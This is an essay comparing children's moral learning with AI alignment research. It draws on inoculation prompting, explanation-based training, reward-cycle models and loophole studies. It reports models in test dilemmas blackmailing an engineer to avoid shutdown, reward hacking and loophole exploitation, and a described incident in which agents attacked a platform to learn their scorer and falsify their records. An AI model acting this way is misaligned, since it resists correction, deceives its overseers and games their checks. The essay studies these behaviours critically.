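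People may also be less sensitive to choice than the theory behind Freedman's study requires. In a replication published in 2024, 39 laboratories had nearly 5,000 students write an essay against their own opinion. Only some had a real choice about whether to write it. Writing the essay moved students' opinions a little, and by about the same amount whether or not they had a choice.

There is good evidence that inoculating a model often leaves the bad behaviour in place but ties it to a cue. Two small models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) cheated almost every time with the inoculating line and almost never without it. Dubiński and colleagues found that models inoculated with the line about malice gave malicious answers again under innocent instructions, such as an instruction to be a truth-seeking AI. They also inoculated a model against taking on Hitler's character, using a line that told it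 to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could then bring the Hitler character back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), instructions best revive a behaviour when they put the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training, whether or not the wording is similar.

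A girl who fibbed about the party wouldn't start lying because someone told her to be truthful. But cues might explain Freedman's result better than he thought. The severe threat was about one man's anger, and a different adult ran the later session. Perhaps the boys who heard it had learned to leave the robot alone when that man might find out, and had drawn no conclusions about themselves. A researcher could check by repeating the study and bringing the man back for half of the later sessions. If boys who had heard the severe threat obeyed again when they saw him, their restraint had been tied to him. The work on models gives a good reason to test this explanation, but doesn't show that it's true.

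### Reasons as well as examples

So far the learner has had to work out what an act means, but parents and developers can also explain it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an email assistant learns that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. Across three kinds of dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 did something seriously wrong 22 per cent of the time.

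Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples, or 30 million tokens, in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation. Misconduct fell only to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples by instructing the assistant to think about its values, and deleted the instruction before training. In these examples the assistant still resisted, but more often explained why. Training on them reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent, and with 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1 per cent.

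Training on just 3 million tokens of a different kind of text worked as well. This text consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces the dilemma, and the assistant gives careful advice. The resulting model also did better than the others on a broader test of misconduct, even though advising someone resembles that test much less than resisting blackmail does.

The 85 million tokens contained reasons too, so the roughly 28-fold advantage is that of advice over near-copies of the test, not of reasons over examples. The advice had also been through an extra step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, misconduct was 19 per cent. The rewriting presumably improved the reasons, but it could have improved much else. The fall from 15 to 3 per cent is better evidence that reasons help, because the assistant's conduct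 was the same in both sets.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, ran a cleaner test. A model spec is a document setting out how a model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences. The first copy's documents explained that the preferred cheeses were affordable, and the second copy's that they were American. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first copy came to prefer cheaper things in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Since only the explanations differed, they must have caused this difference.

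The method also worked on dilemmas like the one about the engineer. Giving models the explanations and then examples cut misconduct from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Neither the explanations nor the examples alone reduced it nearly as much.

Explaining rules to a model had a narrow advantage over adding detail in a study by Li and colleagues. They compared five bare rules with the same rules plus explanations, and with the same rules plus many sub-rules that matched the explanations in length. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing one fault, in which a model twists its own rules to justify doing harm. In one model, the rate of this fault fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with explanations and to 12 per cent with sub-rules.

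### When explanations don't hold

Other experiments suggest that a few contrary examples can undo the effect of explanations. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a shipping business in which a model chooses crews either by a fair-minded charter or by price. After training on 190 million tokens about the charter, and on examples in which the charter and price led to the same choice, a model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time when the two conflicted. When the researchers changed 2 per cent of the examples (164) to favour profit, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

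James Bryan and Nancy Walbek found something similar in children in *Preaching and Practicing Generosity* (1970). Children watched an adult who preached either generosity or greed and who then either gave or kept his winnings. The adult's actions affected how much the children gave, while his preaching mostly affected what they said. If the same is true of honesty, parents who explain its importance and then have a child tell a caller that they are out may be teaching the child to praise honesty but lie anyway.

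Jose and Stastny found an even wider gap between what a model says and how it learns. They had a model read about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to defend this view when challenged. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had read no such documents. A general belief that cheating was fine didn't protect the model the way a single line at the moment of cheating had.

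Explanations aren't always necessary, either. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction, without having it read any documents first. The model improved on 44 of 53 other tests. When they rewarded good conduct only in conversations about health, the model also became less deceptive on other subjects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that stories about well-behaved AIs, including the reasons for their choices, made no lasting difference in realistic tests after the model was trained further.

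### Parents who explain

The human counterpart of these experiments is parental induction, discipline that explains why an act was wrong, especially by pointing out its effect on someone else. The psychologist Martin Hoffman thought it worked through empathy. A father who tells his daughter that her friend is crying because she pushed him draws her attention to the friend's distress and her part in it. She feels bad for her friend and then guilty. She will ignore her father if he applies too little pressure, but too much will make her think about what will happen to her. Hoffman added that she will later remember the message better than who gave it, so it comes to feel like her own. If he is right, the child loses the link between the lesson and the cue that came with it, while an inoculated model retains that kind of link.

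Hoffman and Saltzstein (1967), in *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development*, found that middle-class children whose mothers used more induction tended to show more guilt and other signs of internalisation. The pattern was much weaker for fathers and in working-class families. Krevans and Gibbs (1996), in *Parents' Use of Inductive Discipline*, studied children of about 12 and found that those whose parents explained more were more empathic and more helpful. Differences in empathy could account for the link between explaining and helping, as Hoffman's theory predicts. Later meta-analyses, which mostly measure broader styles of parenting that include explanation, find small links with children's conduct in the expected direction.

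None of these studies assigned parents to explain. It is easier to reason with a child who listens, so good behaviour may lead to explanations as well as result from them. Anderson, Lytton and Romney (1986), in *Mothers' Interactions with Normal and Conduct-Disordered Boys*, had mothers spend time with their own sons and with other people's. Both the mothers of badly behaved boys and the mothers of ordinary boys gave more orders and were more negative with a badly behaved boy. Pinquart's 2017 meta-analysis of research on parenting and problem behaviour also found that each affected the other. Genes could also account for the link, since patient parents may pass on genes that make them patient, and their children might have been considerate without any explanations.

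A few experiments did randomly assign who heard a reason. Ross Parke (1969), in *Effectiveness of Punishment as an Interaction of Intensity, Timing, Agent Nurturance, and Cognitive Structuring*, punished young boys with a loud buzzer for touching certain toys. Boys who were also told that the toys might break touched them less when left alone. But they were alone for only minutes, and a reason about fragile toys is very different from years of talk about other people's feelings.

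### What the models add

The experiments on models use random assignment, which the parenting studies lack. A model's good behavior can't prompt more explanations, as a child's might, and genetic differences can't account for the results. The cheese experiment can therefore show what correlations between mothers and children cannot, that when examples fit more than one rule, an explanation can determine which rule a learner takes from them.

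Children face the same ambiguity. A boy whose mother stops him from riding his neighbour's bicycle might conclude that bicycles are dangerous or that he shouldn't use other people's things. If she tells him the bicycle belongs to Sam, he has a reason to leave Sam's football alone too. This would be a benefit of induction that doesn't depend on empathy. Psychologists could test it by giving children the same prohibition with different reasons and then observing whether they use the football.

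These results don't show how large the benefit is for a child, because the models had already been trained on an enormous amount of moral argument and had learned which reasons usually go with which conduct. An assistant that gives thoughtful advice about a dilemma sounds like someone who wouldn't blackmail an engineer. On the persona account, training on such advice could make the model more likely to take on that character without teaching it any reasons.

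Baines and colleagues invented their charter partly to exclude such prior associations. They also left two of its seven rules out of the later examples, so that the models had only read about them. One model followed these two rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had never read the charter. For another model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The gains were smaller when the text described the rules without showing anyone following them. For a child meeting a rule for the first time, these modest figures are probably a better guide than the dramatic ones from Anthropic, although a child can also see how a friend reacts when she breaks the rule.

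## Do people learn from praise and punishment as a model learns from reward?

Parents often praise or punish a child without giving a reason. They smile, frown, hand over a sticker or take away a toy, and the child has to work out why. Psychologists call these responses evaluative feedback when one person uses them to change another's behavior. A language model gets similar feedback in reinforcement learning, when its replies earn scores. If children respond to praise as a model responds to a score, what researchers learn about badly chosen scores might also apply to badly chosen praise.

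### A sum to collect or a message to read

Suppose a mother praises her daughter each evening for saying that she has brushed her teeth. The girl might conclude that saying so is a good way to get praise, or that her mother thinks brushing is right. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, defined two kinds of learner, one that draws each conclusion.

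The first kind treats feedback as a quantity and tries to collect as much as possible. It gives each action *a* in a situation *s* a value:

Q(s, a) = f₀ + the most it can expect from (γf₁ + γ²f₂ + γ³f₃ + …)

Here f₀ is the action's immediate feedback, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback that follows if the learner makes the most rewarding choices from then on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later feedback count for less.

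The second kind of learner treats feedback as evidence about the behaviour the teacher has in mind, written π*:

P(π* given the feedback so far) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ given s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ given s₂, a₂, π*) × …

The learner starts with an estimate of how likely the teacher is to want each possible behaviour. It multiplies each estimate by how probable each piece of feedback would have been if the teacher had wanted that behaviour. It then does what the teacher most probably wants.

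The two kinds of learner often behave the same way. A toddler who gets a sweet for using the toilet has reason to use it again, whichever kind he is. The two behave differently only when a task takes several steps.

In Ho and colleagues' example, a dog's owner wants it to walk up a path and into the house. She gives it a biscuit for every step towards the house and nothing for a step back. Suppose the path takes four steps, and the exercise ends when the fourth takes the dog indoors. If each biscuit is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the dog can expect the following.

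| What the dog does | Total value |
|---|---|
| Walks straight in | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44 |
| Steps forward and back at the start for ever | 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26 |
| Walks to the doorstep, then steps back and forward for ever | 6.16 |

On the doorstep, the dog can earn one biscuit by going in. Stepping back earns nothing immediately, but it lets the dog step forward for another biscuit, and it can do this repeatedly. Those future biscuits are worth 0.9 + 0.73 + 0.59 + … = 4.74, so a dog that maximises biscuits never goes in. Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle. The owner could break it by giving nearly five biscuits for going indoors, or by taking away about three-quarters of a biscuit each time the dog steps back.

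A dog that took the biscuits as messages about which steps are right would go in. Suppose it believes that its owner gives a biscuit for nine in ten right steps but only one in ten wrong steps. If it starts with even odds, one biscuit for stepping forward raises the odds that forward is right to 9 to 1, and a second raises them to 81 to 1. After that, the dog would learn almost nothing from another biscuit, so it has no reason to go back for one.

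### How do people teach?

Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments to see which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. In the first, 39 people watched virtual dogs take single steps on a grid of nine squares, with a path along two sides, a house at the end and a garden in between. They responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to treats. They also judged which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would enjoy on balance. Going by those judgments, 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of steps that a dog would enjoy on balance.

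They did so in different ways. About 15 rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones, as the message account predicts. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, which neither account had predicted. Perhaps they wanted to teach it to stay on the path first. In a follow-up with 80 people, cycles were about equally common whether people could use only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits or only scolding and praise.

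In the second set, a single dog improved over several days whatever people did. After two perfect days, it walked a pointless loop through the garden and back to the start. The 37 participants still gave it a positive total for the loop, equal to about two-thirds of a treat. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog walked the loop after seven perfect days, and the average total was too small to distinguish from zero. This weakens the result a little, because people who worried about incentives would also have cut their rewards. But the participants were still rewarding the individual correct steps.

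The third set is the most convincing, because people taught programs that actually learned from them. Across three versions, 540 people each trained either a program that maximised feedback or one that inferred what the teacher wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but people were much better at getting the second kind into the house. When a maximiser paced up and down for rewards, its teacher usually kept rewarding it. The same happened when the learner was a muddy four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet. Simulated teachers who saved their rewards for the end of the path could train every program, so the task was possible.

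These experiments show how people teach, and at most suggest how children learn. Ho and colleagues think children and dogs probably do read feedback as messages, since people's usual way of teaching would otherwise fail badly. But a dog that only maximised reward would also have gone into the house if it gave little weight to later rewards. In the biscuit example above, any dog with a γ below about 0.62 would take the biscuit on offer indoors rather than step back for later ones. A real dog might also go in because it was tired or hungry, whereas the programs were maximising only feedback. So the fact that children seldom pace up and down for praise doesn't show that they understand what it means.

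### What happens when the praise stops?

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier theoretical paper, argues that learners *should* read feedback as a message. Its example is a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys and scolds her for keeping them to herself. If she only wants to maximise praise, she has reason to share only when he is there. Once he leaves, she finds that sharing brings no praise and gradually stops, which psychologists call extinction. If she has taken his praise as information, she learns nothing new about sharing from his absence and can carry on.

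She might have learned from him that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as lasting friendships. That belief would fade if the friendships never came. Or she might have learned to like sharing itself, which is closer to what psychologists mean by internalisation.

A learner can also get more information from a message than from a reward. In another of the paper's examples, a mother scolds a toddler for climbing on a chair because he could then reach a knife on the kitchen counter. If he learns only that climbing on chairs gets him scolded, he could still pick up the knife another way. If he works out that his mother thought he was going for the knife, he can learn to leave it alone too. In parental induction, the parent explains the reason to the child, but here the toddler has to infer it.

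Some evidence suggests that the effects of feedback last after the feedback stops. In a study that Ho and colleagues cite, boys aged 8 to 11 learned through praise or scolding whether to give their winnings to another child, and they were still behaving accordingly two weeks later. In another, children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, they were still eating more of it than children who had only been offered it. By contrast, when people trained early learning programs, they tended to stop giving rewards once a program had learned its task, and the program then unlearned it.

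But behaviour that lasts after rewards stop is weak evidence that children read the rewards as messages. The behaviour may simply fade slowly, and children who ate more of the vegetable while the rewards lasted had more chances to get used to the taste. The paper also finds that children whose mothers used milder and less frequent feedback tended to internalise rules better, but a child who readily accepts rules needs less feedback in the first place. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that few studies of praise and punishment had tested the abilities their account requires, and much of their evidence comes from studies of how children imitate.

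### A learner with its own scorer

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, make the strongest attempt to explain lasting values with the machinery of model training. Their learner maximises feedback, as in the first account, but has an extra part to deal with the father's absence. While a caregiver is present, the learner trains a scorer of its own to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver leaves, this internal social reward model supplies rewards instead. The learner's total reward at each step is

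U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

where Rₑ comes from the environment, Rₛ from the caregiver and Rᵢ from the internal scorer. P is 1 when the caregiver is there and 0 otherwise.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner tested this in simulations. The learner moves around a grid of 25 squares with obstacles. Each step forward subtracts 0.045 from its reward, and the caregiver adds 0.4 when it reaches a green square. Ignoring the small discount for delay, a trip of five steps yields 0.4 − 0.225 = 0.175. Without the caregiver, the same trip yields −0.225, so the learner does better by turning on the spot, which has no penalty.

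After the caregiver left at 6,000 rounds, an ordinary learner soon stopped reaching the green square, but a learner with an internal scorer reached it as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. The learner with the scorer could also keep improving alone. After training with one obstacle, it practised with five, guided only by its scorer, and did about as well as a learner that still received the caregiver's rewards.

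The internal scorer could also keep a learner helpful. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second figure reached its goal, which it could do only if the learner first moved a boulder out of the way. After the caregiver had gone, a learner with an internal scorer kept moving boulders for the other figure, while a learner without one stopped.

When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the scorer only a twelfth of the usual data, the learner's internal rewards rose after the caregiver left, but it reached the green square less and less often. This happened because it had found loops that its own scorer rated highly. The case resembles the dog on the doorstep, except that the faulty rewards now come from inside the learner. A child with a half-formed value of this sort might feel proud of saying sorry but keep pushing her friends.

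That is only an illustration, because Rong and Kleiman-Weiner didn't fit their model to data from children. The simulations show that an internal scorer would be enough to make a lesson last, but they don't show that children have one.

The result also depends on the scorer learning only while the caregiver is present. If it had counted every later visit to the green square as unrewarded, it would have learned that the square was worthless, and the good behaviour would presumably have faded. The learner has to know that an absent caregiver's lack of response isn't a judgement of its behaviour. This is the point of the message account, but here the programmers built that knowledge into the learner.

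Rong and Kleiman-Weiner recognise that their learner takes feedback too literally. A human caregiver might naturally praise the learner just as it moved the boulder. It would then learn that moving boulders was the goal, whereas most children would presumably understand that the point was to help.

They also compare the internal scorer with the reward model that developers train on human ratings. Both learn to predict approval and then stand in for the people who gave it. But developers usually release an assistant without its reward model, and they stop the training, so the assistant's conduct can't fade for lack of praise. The internal scorer solves that problem for a child, who keeps learning after her father leaves the room.

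### Where do new rewards come from?

Perhaps the daughter doesn't need a scorer or any insight into her father's mind. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes two ways people could come to find something rewarding that they didn't care about at first. One is conditioned reinforcement, which happens when something neutral regularly comes before something good.

Rigoli's main evidence is an experiment with rats. Researchers repeatedly showed them a visual signal before giving them sugar water, then used a chemical to make them associate the sugar water with sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the signal, so they apparently valued it for itself. By the same process, a girl whose father hugs her whenever she shares might come to like sharing for itself, provided she wanted hugs to begin with.

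A standard rule for this kind of learning is

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α sets the speed. If a hug is worth 1 and α is 0.2, the value of sharing rises from 0 to 0.67 after five hugs and 0.89 after ten. The same rule makes it fall again when the hugs stop, to about 0.29 after five occasions without one. So conditioned reinforcement can explain how sharing becomes attractive, but in this simple form it doesn't explain why it would stay so.

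Rigoli notes that a response that has died out in one place can return in another, and that people largely keep the ethical values they formed when young. Few studies have examined how long acquired rewards last. It's unclear whether a process that works for lights and tones can make someone value something as abstract as generosity. Rigoli suggests that people might generalise from many concrete cases, but calls this speculative.

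The other process is imitation. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) describes a study in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer. At first the discs made no difference, but after the children watched others receive discs, they did better when they could earn discs themselves. They seem to have learned that the discs were worth having by seeing other children get them. Nobody had praised or punished them into wanting discs, so neither account of feedback explains the change.

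### When a reward makes an activity less attractive

A reward can also leave a child less interested in the rewarded activity than before. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the children who had expected the certificate spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the others. *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) reports that other researchers have repeatedly found this effect in preschool and primary-school children. In its own experiments, three-year-olds who received a material reward for sharing equally were later less willing to share at a cost to themselves than those who received praise or no reward.

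The promised and surprise certificates were identical, so the size of the reward can't explain the difference between the two groups. On the message account, a child who is promised a certificate might infer that drawing is something people do only for a prize. Freedman's severe threat to the boys with the robot may have worked similarly.

Reinforcement could still explain this, though. A child who has come to expect a certificate may be disappointed when she draws and gets none, while a child whose certificate was a surprise wasn't expecting another. That disappointment could make drawing unpleasant even if she concluded nothing about what the certificate meant. Rigoli cites a study in which pigeons avoided a signal that food wasn't coming.

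Researchers have also disagreed about how often rewards reduce people's interest in a task. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments in 1999 and concluded that expected material rewards generally reduced later interest, while praise tended to increase it. But in 2001, Judy Cameron and colleagues found a reduction mainly when the task was already interesting, people expected a material reward, and the reward depended only loosely on how well they did. Rewards for dull tasks increased interest. Bardach and Murayama's *The role of rewards in motivation* (2025) still describes studies on both sides.

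The two meta-analyses disagree less than this history suggests. Neither gives parents much reason to fear praise, and both find that promising a prize for something a child already enjoys can backfire. A sticker chart is probably safe for brushing teeth, which is dull, but may not be for sharing if the child already likes to share. Incentives can also backfire with adults. *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (Chao, 2017) reported that they could put people off giving, and a replication in 2024 succeeded.

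Ho and colleagues connect this research with their own by distinguishing rewards that seem designed to control people from rewards that tell them they are doing well. The first kind tends to reduce interest and the second to increase it. If that's right, the same sticker could help one child and discourage another, depending on what each thought it was for.

### Is a model's training really the first account?

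In one sense it obviously is. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely, whether or not the model can identify why they scored well. If developers rewarded a model for each step towards a goal and let it undo its steps, enough training should teach it to pace back and forth like the dog.

But developers often give a whole reply a single score, so the model has no separately rewarded steps to repeat. As with the toddler who gets a sweet for using the toilet, both accounts then predict the same behaviour. If a model learns to give honest answers this way, its behaviour doesn't show which kind of learner it is.

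What a model learns beyond the rewarded conduct does seem to depend on meaning. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, rewards for cheating mostly stopped leading to other misconduct once the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable. As with the certificates, much the same reward had different effects in different circumstances, which a theory based only on the amount of reward can't explain.

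That doesn't mean the model reads messages in Ho and colleagues' sense. The persona account doesn't require the model to form any belief about what its developers want, and neither does the simpler explanation of inoculation prompting, that the prompt leaves training less to change.

Models may also infer what a score is for. Their training data includes a great deal about how developers train models, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' model sometimes wrote that it wanted reward. But a learner can work out a teacher's purpose without adopting it. A pupil who realises what an examiner is looking for may become more interested in the subject, or may just get better at pleasing examiners. Ho and colleagues' experiments don't cover the second possibility. Their message-reading programs infer what the teacher wants and then do it, while their maximisers don't infer it at all. A more capable maximiser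 could infer what the teacher wants and use that to collect more reward.

Ho and colleagues left the question of how learners interpret feedback to future research, and a version of the dog's task could test it with children. Five-year-olds could follow a path of coloured tiles to a box, and each correct step would earn them a token to exchange for sweets. An adult would hand the tokens to half of the children, and a machine would dispense them to the other half. If children paced back and forth to collect more tokens from the machine but walked straight to the box for the adult, they would be treating the tokens as a message only when a person gave them. If both groups paced, praise would look more like a score, though a child who paced in front of the adult might still know what the adult wanted.

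## Is a child's use of loopholes the same thing as reward hacking?

A child can know exactly what an adult wants and still do something else. In a story that psychologists use, a girl called Avni is playing in a messy room. Her mother says she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. Avni piles her toys on the bed and carries on playing, which follows her mother's words but not what her mother meant.

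Reward hacking looks similar, since a model that pads its replies to raise its score also satisfies a measure while defeating its purpose. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare the difficulty of setting goals for an AI system to that of writing laws without loopholes, because adults will work hard to follow the letter of a law while evading its spirit when it suits them. If Avni and the model are doing the same thing, research on reward hacking might help explain why children use loopholes and what would stop them.

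### When do children use loopholes?

For *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) asked 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents said that 60 per cent of the children used loopholes or had used them in the past, typically once every few days to every few weeks. One child read a single sentence after being told to do some reading, and another, told to stop jumping on that couch, moved to the other one. Parents of the 62 children who had given up loopholes said the behaviour started at 5.6 years old on average, peaked at 7.4 and ended at 9.3.

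These ages are rough because they depend on parents' memories and on parents' ability to tell a loophole from an honest misunderstanding. Some parents reported loopholes at age two, but Bridgers and colleagues think these were probably misunderstandings. The average age for stopping may also be too low, because it leaves out children who hadn't stopped.

*Learning Loopholes* (2025), in the journal Child Development, describes the survey and three experiments, with 733 participants in total. In one experiment, according to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'*, 108 children judged how much trouble a child in a story would get into. Four-year-olds expected as much trouble for using a loophole as for ignoring the parent, while children aged five to eight expected less for the loophole. In another, 140 children tried to invent loopholes, and could do so reliably by age eight. In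 the third, children aged five to ten predicted that other children would be more likely to use a loophole when parent and child wanted different things.

Loopholes seem to spare children only a little trouble. In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) had children rate trouble on a four-point scale. On average, they expected a loophole to cause about 0.4 points less trouble than refusing, but 1.8 points more than obeying. By that estimate, Avni avoids less than a fifth of the trouble that tidying up would have avoided. She may have other reasons for using a loophole, such as getting to keep playing or making her mother laugh. Adults in the 2021 research expected parents to find loopholes funnier than obedience or refusal.

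Bridgers and colleagues suggest that children use loopholes less as they get older because they can't so easily claim to have misunderstood, and because loopholes become less funny. Neither reason implies that the children have become more willing to obey. *Flirting with resistance*, an interview study, quotes 13-year-olds who pretended not to hear a request or waited for a parent to ask again. A ten-year-old who has stopped using loopholes therefore may not have internalised her parents' rules.

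### What does it take to use one?

On Bridgers and colleagues' account, Avni is using a loophole only if she knows what her mother meant, wants something that conflicts with it, and wants to avoid openly refusing. If she had misunderstood her mother, putting the toys on the bed would be an honest mistake. If she hadn't minded stopping, she would have put the toys away, and if she hadn't cared about getting into trouble, she could have left them on the floor.

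Bridgers and colleagues also outline how a child might look for a loophole. She first works out the most likely meaning of the request. If obeying it in that sense would mean giving up too much, she reconsiders the other possible meanings and gives more weight to those that are useful to her. Here is how that might work for Avni, with invented numbers.

| What her mother might mean | Probability | Usefulness to Avni | Probability × usefulness |
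|---|---|---|---|
| Put the toys away | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Get the toys off the floor | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Leave the toys where they are | 0% | 25 | 0 |

Avni acts on the second meaning although she thinks her mother probably didn't intend it. Leaving the toys on the floor would suit her even better, but her mother's words can't mean that, so doing it would be refusal. A learner that ignored how likely each meaning was and chose whatever was most useful to it wouldn't be using a loophole, even if it also ended up with toys on the bed.

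Laura Wagner, a developmental psychologist interviewed by Scientific American, thinks loopholes and lies take similar skills, and children get better at both at around the same age. Tomer Ullman, one of the researchers on the loophole studies, told the website BOLD that parents shouldn't worry about loopholes or try to reduce them, since they seem to be a natural part of development and require many skills. Lying also takes skill and comes naturally, so his reasons are more reassuring about a child's intelligence than about her honesty.

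### Do models meet the same conditions?

The best-known early case of reward hacking meets none of these conditions. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and it never finished the race. Nobody had told it that the point was to win, so it had no intended meaning to get around. It also had no aim that conflicted with its instructions and nobody whose anger it might want to avoid. Murthy and colleagues compare accusing such a system of cheating to calling a collapsed bridge lazy.

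Language models are harder to dismiss, because they have learned a lot about what people mean by their words. Murthy and colleagues tested several models available in 2023, including GPT-3. The larger models' ratings of how much trouble a loophole would cause were similar to children's. But even the best models were only about as good as five-year-olds at inventing loopholes, and they often had the child in the story hide something or pretend instead of using a loophole.

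Later models did better. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, while complying with the user. The user then asked for "some". In 318 of 480 trials, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave away just one object. In a separate test, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one. In one trial, it wrote that "some" was ambiguous and that a single pencil would satisfy the request while giving away the least.

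Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer, so they also tested whether models would change how they read a rule when doing so earned more points. In a card game, a card that was diamond-shaped and had a white background or had a letter H earned 10 points, and any other card earned 90. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew a black heart with an H. It first read the rule in the way that gave it 10 points, then argued for another reading that gave it 90. The researchers also swapped the two scores, so a model that always read the rule the same way would average 50. Claude scored above that, though far below the maximum.

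These models met the first condition, at least as far as their answers can show. The other two are doubtful, because the researchers had supplied both the conflicting goal and the duty to comply. The models that gave away one object did so whether they had 10 or 10,000, and whether the objects were paper clips or sports cars. A child has less reason to risk trouble over a paper clip than over a sports car. In stories about requests from bosses, colleagues and subordinates, the requester's rank had no consistent effect on the models, although it does affect people. The models behaved more as if they had been given two instructions and could satisfy both by giving away one object.

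More recently, agents have gone to great lengths to find out how they are scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately on a security test, found a way to exchange messages. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and that they expected the scorer to check whether they had solved the task in the intended way.

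These agents plainly knew what their instructions meant. But no reading of the instructions allowed the attack, and many of the agents looked for ways to falsify the record of what they had done. Avni, by contrast, could show her mother the bed and argue her case. The agents were more like pupils who break into the examiner's office for the marking scheme and then forge their working. Their behaviour is a serious worry about AI, but it resembles ordinary cheating more than the use of a loophole.

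### Where does the conflict come from?

A model that understands its designers perfectly can still differ from Avni in its goal. Avni wanted to play before her mother said anything. The instruction got in her way, and without it she would have gone on playing on the floor. In reward hacking, the learner pursues the score that its designers gave it, so the boat circles only because circling earns points.

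A closer human equivalent of reward hacking would be a child who pushes her toys under a rug to earn a sticker for a clear floor. Hartshorne and May's pupils, who copied from the answer key to improve their marks, also come close. Neither case requires an ambiguous request or a child who wants to avoid refusing one. The loophole studies concern requests that conflict with what a child wants, so they provide little evidence about what children do to earn rewards.

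The difference affects how adults should respond to loopholes. A designer can often stop a particular reward hack by changing what earns points, such as by rewarding the boat only for finishing the race. Avni's mother could likewise tell her to put the toys in the box, but Avni would still want to play and might climb in to play with them. Letting her finish her game first could work better, because it would remove her reason to look for a loophole. Children expect more loopholes when parent and child want different things, which gives this idea some support, though the finding concerns their predictions about others, not their own behavior.

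### Is using a loophole morally wrong?

Most requests in these studies are about things like toys, snacks and screens, where a loophole seldom hurts anyone. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) tested whether people judge loopholes as leniently when the act itself is wrong. They had 360 adults read stories about other adults. In a neutral story, a housemate tells Omar not to bounce his ball in the kitchen, so he bounces it in the living room. In a moral story, Finn takes a parcel from a neighbour's porch. When his friend tells him to put that package back, he does so and takes a different one.

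In the neutral stories, participants expected a loophole to cause about 1.1 points less trouble than refusal on a scale from 0 to 10. In the moral stories, the difference was only about 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants also didn't find the loopholes in the moral stories funny. Parece and colleagues then had another 150 people compare loopholes and refusals directly, to test whether a loophole might seem worse than refusing, and found that it didn't.

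One explanation is that a housemate's rule about the ball depends on the housemate, so its exact wording matters. Theft would be wrong even if Finn's friend had said nothing, so the words "that package" give Finn no excuse. Young children make a similar distinction when they say that hitting would be wrong even if adults allowed it. If they also apply it to loopholes, a girl's tricks with her toys show how she handles her mother's authority, and may reveal little about whether she would steal. Her parents would have more reason to worry if she were told to stop hitting her sister and started kicking her instead. Bridgers and colleagues think such a child might get into more trouble than one who kept hitting.

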